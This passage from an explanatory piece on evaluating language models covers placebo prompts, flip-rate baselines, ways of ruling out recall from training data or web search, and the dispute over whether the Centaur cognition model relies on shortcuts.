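Irrelevant text can do harm even when it offers no rival answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied this in five small open models. One of their examples asks the model to continue "The capital of Germany is". They measured how different opening sentences changed the raw score for "Berlin", from which the model calculates its probability:

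| Sentence placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers reduced accuracy almost as much as the false statement about Munich. The researchers traced part of the effect to a small group of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. When an irrelevant sentence was added, some of these heads attended less to the question, so they contributed less to the right answer and more to words like "computers". Preventing about ten heads from attending to the added text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

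The sentence about France shows the opposite risk. It doesn't mention Germany, but it raises the score for "Berlin" because it shows what kind of answer the question calls for. So a placebo can help the model if it is too close to the subject, or distract it if it is too far away.

Input length also affects accuracy, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added up to 30,000 tokens, or word pieces, of unrelated essays to short problems. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Scores also fell when the padding was blank space, and when the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it.

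*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that this measures how much length lowers accuracy. On the same set of questions, another small model scored 59.1 percent without padding, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9 percent when that text was masked, and 36.0 percent with blank space. Large blank or masked stretches are poor placebos because they are unlike ordinary training text, so ordinary sentences are better. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Their accuracy stayed near 100 percent when researchers added neutral paragraphs, but fell sharply when paragraphs of the same length argued for a wrong answer.

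The experimenter should run both the placebo and the no-claims baseline. Suppose the model scores 58 without claims, 52 with a placebo and 70 with the real claims. The real claims raise the score by 12 points over the no-claims baseline and by 18 over the placebo. The second gain is larger only because the placebo lowered the score by 6 points, and relevant claims may not distract the model in the same way. Reporting only the 18-point gain would exaggerate what the claims contributed.

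### Comparing flips with harmless rewording

Models sometimes change their answers when nothing important in the prompt has changed, so the flip rate, the share of questions on which an edit changes the answer, needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of edit on 919 medical exam questions on which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, swapping the gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1 percent. The difference was well within chance, so the 14.9 percent flip rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 percent. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038), but it was only 1.4 percentage points.

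The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of tokens changed by harmless rewording rose from 5 to 60 percent. If the experimenter reverses a claim in three places but rewords only a single word, the claim will look more important than it is.

The researchers then rechecked an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 statistical tests comparing changes to gender or style with matched rewording, and only five showed a significant effect. None of the five involved gender, and all of them involved the smaller of two models and text with added exclamations and words like "really".

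Running the same prompt repeatedly does not replace comparing the edit with rewording, because repeats measure only the randomness in a model's output, while rewording also measures its sensitivity to phrasing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly change them more than rewording did.

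A baseline this demanding might hide real effects, so the researchers checked that their method could detect one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87 percent of cases for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger one. Similarly, in the veltarin test, the experimenter can flip the claim and then ask the model whether the enzyme drives the scarring. If that answer does not change, the model missed the edit, and its prediction about the trial is weak evidence of how it reasons.

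Rewording can also change the meaning by accident, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. If flipping a claim changes no more predictions than rewording it does, that doesn't prove the model ignored the claim. The baseline matters less when the effect is very large. Windisch and colleagues did not include a plain rewording, but reversing the results changed nearly every answer, far more than rewording does. Claim flips usually need to be compared with rewording, because even a model that reasons well may change only some of its predictions.

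The direction of the changes is also informative. Suppose an experimenter flips a claim in each of 100 papers like veltarin's, so that every drug should now fail, and 30 answers change. Harmless rewording changes 12, so the excess is 18. If 27 of the 30 went from "yes" to "no" and 3 from "no" to "yes", while the rewording moved 6 in each direction, then flipping the claims produced a net shift of 24 answers toward failure and the rewording produced no net shift.

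## Ruling out recall from training and from web search

Even with a perfectly redacted prompt, the model could still recall the veltarin trial from training, because the prompt has to keep the claims, and these alone may be enough for the model to recognize the trial. If the model can search the web, it can also look the trial up.

The weakest defense is to tell the model to ignore what it knows, and the strongest is to use results that nobody has published.

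### Telling the model to forget

An instruction such as "use only knowledge from before January 2023" is easy to add but works poorly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared error. Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

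If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. It closed only 48 percent of the gap between them. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics, perhaps because so much of the training text covers elections and wars.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't expose recall from training. When Li and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning, about 98 percent of the steps mentioned nothing from after the date in the instruction, but the models still did better on the old questions. The three models specially trained in reasoning wrote slightly cleaner steps than the others but had a larger gap (0.097 against 0.067).

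### Hiding the names

Replacing names with codes is almost as easy, and it removes a cue the model may need to recall the result. Cuccarese (2026, *Epistemic Blinding*) turned this into a test by running each prompt twice in separate sessions, once with real names and once with codes. Each name gets the same code everywhere, so the model can still connect facts about the same thing.

Cuccarese gave Claude a table of 100 genes for each of four cancers. Seven numbers described each gene, such as how often tumors carry a mutation in it, and Claude had to choose and rank the 20 best drug targets from these numbers alone. Hiding the gene names changed 16 percent of the top 20, or about three genes per list. For each cancer, the lists made with and without names contained the same number of genes that approved drugs already target.

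In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the famous cancer gene KRAS fifth when a code replaced its name and first when the name was visible. With the name visible, Claude justified the ranking by "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the table. In a second experiment, Claude picked the 20 best-value companies in the S&P 500 stock index from their financial figures. Hiding the companies' ticker symbols changed 6 to 8 of the 20 picks in each of five runs.

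Some of these changes may be due to chance. Cuccarese ran each cancer only once per condition and does not report how much two runs of the same prompt differ. If two runs with the names visible also differed by two genes, the names would account for only about one of the three changes. The remark about KRAS is better evidence of recall, because it contains a fact from outside the table.

A code also hides only the name, so other details can still reveal what it stands for. About 42 percent of the colorectal tumors in the data had a KRAS mutation, and Cuccarese warns that this figure alone effectively identifies the gene. An analyst can rescale such numbers, group them broadly or leave them out, but must keep the enzyme in the veltarin paper.

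Blinding can also remove information that the model should use. A drug name ending in "-mab" shows that the drug is a monoclonal antibody, and a systematic chemical name describes a molecule's structure. If the answer depends on such a fact, replacing the name with a code will lower the score even of a model that reasons, and the experimenter may mistake the drop for lost recall. A better prompt gives the fact without the name, for example "Drug A, a monoclonal antibody". Cuccarese does not claim that blinded rankings are more accurate, and someone choosing a drug target would want to know that drugs against KRAS already work.

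In *PHYSGYM*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) reduced the prior knowledge available to models in steps. Models had to discover the equation behind each of 97 simulated physics problems by running up to 100 experiments, in which they chose the inputs and saw the outputs. At level 1, they had a full description of the problem. Level 2 removed the description, level 3 also removed the explanations of the variables, and level 4 also replaced names such as *m* for mass with neutral labels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

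| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

Only the last step hides names alone, and the three models solved 5, 4 and 9 fewer problems after it. The first step lowered the totals for Gemini and o4-mini far more, but that drop is not evidence of recall, because a model could use the description to derive the equation. The names also had a legitimate use, since a model that sees *m* can guess that it stands for a mass. Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved with less information but failed with more, so the totals are more informative than any single problem.

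### Testing for the memory itself

An experimenter can also measure whether the model remembers a result. The simplest test is to identify the trial, leave out everything else and ask for the outcome, as the DOI-only condition did in the cancer-trial study. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a version for share prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the price went up or down that day. The model was to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. Their measure of recall is

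*P*(up) + *P*(down),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means that it abstains. Kodak's shares soared on July 29, 2020, after news of a large government loan. For that date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Average recall was well above zero for dates in the training period and fell almost to zero right after the cutoff in December 2023. To check whether the model's forecasts relied on recall, Gao and colleagues had it forecast the next day's price from news headlines. In the training period, each step up in the forecast, for example from neutral to positive, went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, this gap was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. After the cutoff, stronger recall had no measurable effect on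 the gap.

The same check would work for trials like veltarin's. The experimenter asks the model about each trial by name, then compares how much the claims help on trials it recalls well and on trials it recalls poorly. If the claims help only on the well-recalled trials, they are probably triggering recall.

A model that guesses confidently also scores near 1, so a high value doesn't prove recall. A low value doesn't rule it out either, because a model may withhold an answer it could recall. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023. It reported no meeting, which fit its stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered November 15, which was correct. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. But if models withhold answers about dates after their stated cutoff,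 that could explain part of the sharp fall that Gao and colleagues found.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for traces of memory in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering. They ran each model with and without a passage in the prompt, recorded the activity in selected layers, and trained a simple classifier on the differences to tell whether the passage was in the model's training data. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the classifier could pick out the training passage 71 to 95 percent of the time, depending on which of nine open models was tested. Methods that use only how predictable the text is to the model were right 55 to 60 percent of the time.

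The 250 test passages came from Wikipedia, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. All nine models came out in 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the newer pages too. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell old text from new. The signal remained when Yu and colleagues matched the two halves by topic, but it collapsed on another benchmark, MIMIR. They attribute the collapse to differences in subject matter within MIMIR.

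The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for models such as GPT and Claude. It detects only whether the model trained on a passage, and Yu and colleagues stress that this does not show whether a particular answer came from memory. In a held-out control, such a probe could flag papers to leave out, but it couldn't show that a paper is safe to use.

### Results newer than the model

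A model can't have learned a result that became public after its training ended, but both dates can be hard to establish. Developers state a cutoff as a guide to when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that its training included nothing later. The cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, and later training on users' preferences may add newer facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff.

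A company's standing instructions to its model can also include facts from after the training cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the test results. Using only results from after the model's release is safer still, provided that the developer doesn't update the model or its instructions later.

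The result may also have been public before the paper was. Veltarin's developer would probably announce the outcome in a press release and at a conference before a journal published it, so the relevant date is when anyone first made the result public.

Wu, Lu and colleagues took this precaution in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Their question set, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They searched several databases, including preprint servers, for each paper's earliest date, and removed names that the papers had coined. Some questions ask whether an advance will happen by a certain date, and others ask which of four approaches will achieve it. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent on advances after its cutoff, and the change in percentage points from its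 accuracy on earlier advances.

| Model | Cutoff | Yes-or-no | Change | Multiple choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1 | −1.2 | 79.2 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6 | +3.1 | 69.9 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0 | −0.8 | 58.9 | −3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6 | +5.0 | 46.6 | −3.1 |

Two older models, whose training cutoffs predate all the advances, scored 45.3 and 51.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions. Chance is 50 percent, and "no" was the right answer to 57 percent of these questions. On multiple choice, where chance is 25 percent, accuracy was only 3 to 6 points lower for advances after a model's cutoff than for earlier ones, so recall seems to have contributed little.

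The yes-or-no questions are a poor test of recall. When the researchers let four models search the web freely, the models answered only 58 to 78 percent of these questions correctly, although many of the papers were online. One reason may be that a language model wrote the "no" questions by altering real findings, and the answer is "no" because the paper's abstract does not support the altered version. For example, one paper found that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts. The altered question added "for particle sizes below 2 nm", and GPT-5.4 found the paper but answered "yes". The altered claim might be true. Near-chance scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that models cannot forecast science.

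On a sample of 100 advances in AI, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5 percent for the model. So the questions contain some signal, but recall is a problem with people too, because they took part after many of the advances had happened and the researchers could only ask them to skip any they recognized.

Another weakness of comparing scores before and after a cutoff is that the two groups contain different questions. CUSP also asks when each advance will happen, and scores on these questions rose after the cutoff, the opposite of what recall would cause. The models tend to predict dates that are too late, which lowers their scores less when the true date is late. Small samples also add noise. With 100 trials on each side of the cutoff and accuracy near 75 percent, a difference of up to 12 points could easily be due to chance.

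One solution is to give the same questions to models with different cutoffs. Li and colleagues did this with questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but, by their dating, before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. On questions that were new to both, the two scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21), so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from its training data. Several such pairs would be stronger evidence, since any two models differ in more than their cutoffs.

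Another test compares the claims effect on trials from before the cutoff with the effect on held-out trials from after it. In the earlier example with 100 trials, the effect was 22 points for a model that reasoned and 42 points for one that recalled each trial once the claims identified it. On the held-out trials, the first model's effect should still be 22 points and the second's should fall to zero. The two groups of trials need not be equally easy to guess, but the claims should be about equally informative in both.

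The main drawback is that few results are recent enough, and their number keeps shrinking. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about the future for last year's models is in this year's training data.

### Results nobody has published

The most secure test is to collect the prediction before the result exists. For a drug trial, that could mean waiting years. CUSP includes some questions of this kind. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that use computers, was 79.6 percent, and the researchers asked models when it would reach 83 percent. It reached 83 percent in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

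A faster approach is to use results as soon as they are published. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on a benchmark, given only a description that left out its name. In their streaming test, they collected 79 scores from 52 new papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions were off by an average of 15.0 points on a 100-point scale, or 14.1 points when it could search the web. Predicting the average score every time would have given an average error of 25.5 points.

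GPT-5's average error was also nearly the same on scores from 2023 and 2024 (14.7 points) as on scores from 2025, after its cutoff (14.8). Together these results suggest that it was not simply recalling the scores. But the sample is small (79 records), and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some indirect leakage may remain, for example through descriptions of similar benchmarks.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers were unpublished. Some problems came from experts' private notes, but more often an expert had changed the conditions in a recent paper so that its published answer no longer applied. All but a few of the answers were numbers that would be hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Guessing or remembering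 published answers can't explain these scores.

Recall is still not completely ruled out. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot be sure the solutions didn't leak. One solution also appeared in print after the tests. Another problem with unpublished answers is that no outsider has checked them. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

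Even when a problem's answer is unpublished, a model may still remember other relevant results. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from earlier papers, and the models usually produced them without looking them up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, though the models may have derived some formulas afresh. Such recall is acceptable in a test of problem-solving, but an experimenter who wants to find out whether a model used a particular paper in its prompt still needs the no-claims baseline.

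The easiest way to get new answers is to change the conditions of a known problem. *PHYRD* (2026) contains 63 problems about reproducing published physics results and 43 that modify the theory behind a published result, and its makers plan to add dated problems from new research. This method works in mathematics and physics, where an expert can calculate the new answer. It would not work for a trial of veltarin, because no one can calculate how the trial would have ended if veltarin had been slightly different.

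### Keeping the answer out of web searches

Web access can undo all of these precautions, so the experimenter should switch it off unless search is part of what the test measures. Blocking the connection is safer than telling the model not to search. For the runs without web access, Chandra and colleagues kept the agents in closed environments that could contact only the model's provider, and then checked the logs for escapes.

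If the model has to search, a filter that returns only pages from before the result can still let in later information, as Paleka and colleagues showed with examples. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Even if the pages are that old, today's search engine ranks them using what people have cared about since.

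El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They ran searches for about 390 forecasting questions, set the filter to the day each question opened, and had a language model grade the pages for leaks. For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained strong evidence from after that day. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. These figures are approximate because the model's grades exactly matched human labels on only 76 percent of a sample.

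The leaks came about in four ways:

- Site owners had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article had a sidebar of current news. One from 2016 linked to a report of a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page gave the wrong date for itself. One that was "last updated" in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page left something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

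Veltarin's trial registry page could leak the results in the first way, because the developer may add them to a page first posted before the trial began.

These leaks greatly improved forecast scores. On 93 questions from after its cutoff, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 both without pages and with leak-free pages, hardly better than always answering "50 percent". With pages that leaked strongly, its score improved to 0.11.

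A second language model can screen web search results before the first model sees them. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), such a filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also removed 30 percent of the harmless results, according to another model's verdicts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar filter so that models can practice on past events without the wait that a live test requires. If the filter is too loose, the model can copy leaked results, but making it too strict lowers the score of a model that would have used the harmless pages well.

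A frozen collection of old pages avoids most of this. Ye and colleagues saved a copy of public Reddit posts and let models read only those from before each forecast date. No one can update the saved posts, and other researchers can repeat the test with the same material, but the set of sources is much narrower. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple search program that only matches words, or one built on an older language model, to avoid rankings shaped by later events, although either may find less.

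The search may also turn up the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes pages that merely identify the benchmark, pages that give a question's context, such as the article it came from, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Removing a source's name doesn't prevent this. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in search, about 70 percent of the papers behind their questions became identifiable, so for their main search experiment they built a search tool that excluded those papers.

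On CUSP's multiple-choice questions about advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 82 percent without search, 77 percent with search limited to material from before the cutoff, and 92 percent with open search. For advances before the cutoff, even the limited search raised its score from 85 to 94 percent, probably because the papers themselves predated the limit. A search's date limit therefore has to fall before the result became public, and a limit set at the model's training cutoff may be too late.

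## What it means when performance survives missing input

If a model still does well after an experimenter removes part of its prompt, it didn't need that part. People often draw stronger conclusions, for example that the model never uses the missing text or doesn't understand the task. Both came up in a dispute over Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

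### What Centaur's makers claimed

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on transcripts of 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript begins with the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. In one experiment, participants see trees with more or fewer leaves and branches, and press one key to plant a tree or another to reject it. Centaur has to predict which key the participant presses next.

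Here the outcome is the participant's next choice, and the supplied claims are the instructions and the descriptions of each trial. But the prompt also contains the participant's earlier choices, which a model can use to predict the next one because people tend to repeat themselves.

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the key the participant pressed. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly among *k* keys scores ln *k*, or 0.69 for two keys. Suppose a participant choosing between two keys repeats the previous key on 90 percent of trials. A program that always gives the previous key a probability of 0.9 will average 0.33, far better than guessing, without any information about the task.

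Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44 on average (lower is better), against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat these specialized models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the story behind a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets (0.51 against 0.61), and when a gambling task had three options instead of two (0.42 against 0.98). The researchers presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition.

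### Two critiques that removed parts of the prompt

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur on four experiments. In two, they removed nearly everything from the prompt except the allowed answers and the participant's past choices. One of these was a judgment task in which participants rate something from several cues. Without the cues, the prompt was just a list of earlier ratings, but Centaur still beat the specialized models. In other tasks, Xie and Zhu kept the description and removed the past choices, and Centaur underperformed. They concluded that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

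Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best, and changed the prompt in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and kept the record of the trials.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time, whatever else the prompt contained. (Some press reports describe this as an order to choose option A.)

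Centaur beat the specialized models on all four tasks, both when it was given no instructions and when it was given the misleading one. When it was given only the choices, it did significantly better than those models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The earlier study's exact scores appear only in a chart, but Oh and Gobet (2026) reran Centaur on the same tasks with similar edits in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. In the table, "history only" means the past choices and a short list of the allowed keys. The scores for the specialized models come from Binz and colleagues.

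| Task | Full prompt | No instructions | History only | Specialized model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling with related options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judgment from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning several tasks by reward | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Liu and Ding found that removing the instructions reduced Centaur's performance only slightly. With only the history, it still did better than guessing on three tasks. On the tree task it did no better than guessing, but it outperformed the specialized model because that model predicted people worse than a coin flip would. Beating a specialized model is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless that model is better than guessing.

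The missing instructions also matter less than they seem to, because the trial records repeat much of their content. For example, one line of the tree transcript shows that the participant rejected a tree, got 0 points, and would have gotten 50 by planting it. A reader could work out the aim of the game from a few such lines. Liu and Ding added the misleading order because they saw this problem.

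However, Centaur's failure to follow the order to always answer "J" is weak evidence that it didn't understand the order. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the record in the same prompt shows a participant pressing several different keys. A psychologist who read that transcript would expect the participant to keep ignoring the order, so a good forecaster wouldn't answer "J" every time either.

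### The replies

The main reply to the critics comes from Liu and Ding's own results. On all four tasks, Centaur predicted people's behavior significantly better with the full prompt than with any of the three altered prompts. It therefore used some of the text they removed or replaced, though it did fairly well without it.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* He added that four tasks are too few to refute the broader research program, but that Liu and Ding had "done enough to shift the burden of proof". Ding said they meant to distinguish performing well from "performing well for the right reasons", not to deny Centaur's value. Centaur's makers did not respond to Live Science's questions.

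The choice of tasks also limits what the critiques show. Each covered four of the 160 experiments, and Liu and Ding picked theirs because Centaur did best on them. Shortcuts could be more or less common in those tasks than in the others.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, removed the participant's history in another way, by letting Centaur play the experiments alone, so the prompt contained its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one game, one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the rates swap after 50 rounds. People usually notice and switch machines after several rounds. A program that mostly repeats the player's previous choice predicts these choices well, because it is wrong mainly around the switch. If the program plays alone, it repeats its own previous choice and may never switch.

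Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama switched more convincingly. Binz and colleagues had run a test of this kind on another gambling task and reported that Centaur scored about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left. The history of human choices therefore seems to account for a good part of Centaur's success, though the two teams disagree about how much of that success remains without it.

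### Masking the content and keeping the layout

Deleting a trial's description removes both what the participant saw and the regular pattern of sentences around each choice. A model might use that pattern to find the choices without using the sentences' content. Content masking separates the two by replacing specific values with placeholders while keeping the layout. For example, "You are instructed to press F and get 85 points" becomes "You are instructed to press F and get some points".

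Oh and Gobet used masking on smaller models of the same kind as Centaur. They trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same transcripts. Several of these predicted new participants about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion. The researchers then divided the prompt into four parts: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant sees), the feedback, and the history of choices. They tested eight of the models on 27 experiments with progressively less of the prompt, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

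retention = (ln *k* − score with the edited prompt) / (ln *k* − score with the full prompt).

Retention is 1 if the edit doesn't worsen the model's score, 0 if the model then does no better than guessing, and negative if it does worse than guessing. For example, on the reward-learning task, where lower scores are better, Centaur scored 0.57 with the full prompt and 0.77 with the content masked, and guessing scores 1.10. Its retention is (1.10 − 0.77)/(1.10 − 0.57), or about 0.62.

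| Prompt | Average retention, eight smaller models | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| Stimuli and feedback also masked | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| History only | −0.26 | 11.7% |

Oh and Gobet write in their abstract that masking "destroys 75.7% of learned information", but that figure is masking's share of the total fall in retention. Retention fell by 1.26, from 1.00 to −0.26, and masking accounts for 0.96 of that, or about 76 percent. Masking removed about 96 percent of the models' original advantage over guessing, and masking and the loss of the instructions together left the models doing worse than guessing.

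The researchers conclude that neither the history of choices nor the layout is enough to explain the models' predictions. That is right on average, but the results differed widely between experiments. With only the history, the models did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments, and very low scores in the other seven pulled the average below zero.

Some of those very low scores depend on which baseline is used for chance. In one experiment, participants choose between spaceships V and X on some trials and between M and D on others. The masked prompt lists all four keys but doesn't show which two are available on a given trial. Guessing between the two available keys scores 0.69 and guessing among all four scores 1.39, where lower is better. Centaur scored 1.18 with the masked prompt, which is worse than the 0.69 baseline Oh and Gobet use but better than guessing among all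 four keys. Part of the information the model lost was which two keys the participant could press.

### What the masking result says about Centaur

The 75.7 percent comes from the smaller models, so it can't settle the dispute by itself. Centaur's scores with the full prompt are similar, but it may reach its predictions differently. But Oh and Gobet also ran the same edits on Centaur and published the scores for each experiment.

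Masking the content made Centaur's predictions worse in all 27 experiments, which is good evidence against the claim that it attends only to past choices. But its masked score was still better than guessing in 17 of them. Its median retention, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.47. The mean is −0.23 because five experiments are far below zero. The other 22 also average about 0.47.

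In a typical experiment, the history and layout alone give Centaur nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the rest depends on the instructions and on what the participant saw and was told. Xie and Zhu were therefore right that Centaur can achieve much of its performance without the task, though models of this kind also use more than the history, as Oh and Gobet say. These results don't show that Centaur's predictions come from anything like human thought. Oh and Gobet don't regard such models as theories of cognition. They propose using them to estimate how predictable people's choices are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave unexplained.

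### Inputs a model can do without but still uses

Researchers who study language tests call a score on an incomplete prompt, such as the no-claims baseline, a partial-input baseline. Many arguments about these baselines come from tests of natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Gururangan and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple program could correctly classify about 67 percent of the items in one such test from the second sentence alone, compared with about a third by guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

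In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, But They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger found that a model trained on this flawed test could still take the first sentence into account, even though its training data had often made this unnecessary. To check whether models with high scores ignored the first sentence, they wrote 600 items with that sentence edited and looked at whether the model responded to the edits.

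The same can happen with the veltarin papers. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 trials without the claims, because it recognizes many of the drugs, and on 82 with them. The two-point difference shows that the model can do almost as well without the claims, but not whether it uses them when they are there. The experimenter can test that by reversing the claim about the enzyme. If 40 answers change, compared with 5 after harmless rewording, the model does use the claims.

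### Shortcuts that need more than one part of the prompt

A low score on an incomplete prompt suggests that the remaining text contains no easy clues, but the full prompt may still contain one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) by building artificial tests in which a trivial pattern revealed every answer, but only to a program that could see both parts of the input.

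Suppose each trial report has a code letter in the introduction and another in the methods section, and the trial succeeded exactly when the two letters match. If successes and failures are equally common, and each letter appears equally often in successful and failed trials, neither letter alone helps predict the outcome, so a model that sees only one section will be right half the time. A model that sees both sections can get every answer right by comparing the two letters, without any scientific reasoning.

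Feng and colleagues also found such patterns in a real natural language inference test. Earlier researchers had labeled some items "hard" because a program that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. When Feng and colleagues also gave such a program a few trivial patterns from the first sentence, it solved 15 percent of the hard items.

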